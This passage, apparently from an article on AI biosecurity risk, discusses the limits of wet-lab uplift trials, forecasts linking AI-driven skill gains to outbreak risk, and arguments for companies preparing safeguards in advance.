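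Righetti warns that trials may underestimate what people could achieve outside them. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and other developers may later build tools that make it more useful. Hong and colleagues also say their results shouldn't be used to estimate the worst case. For misuse, the average participant matters less than the most capable ones, and a trial in which nine people finished can provide very little evidence about them.

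In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. It makes sense that the risk would rise proportionally less than the benefit, since laboratory skill is only one of the things an attacker would need.

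The reassuring view was reasonable for novices using mid-2025 models, but it is much less secure for current models because developers have since fixed some of the errors that held people back. Righetti argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed, since building and testing them can take months.
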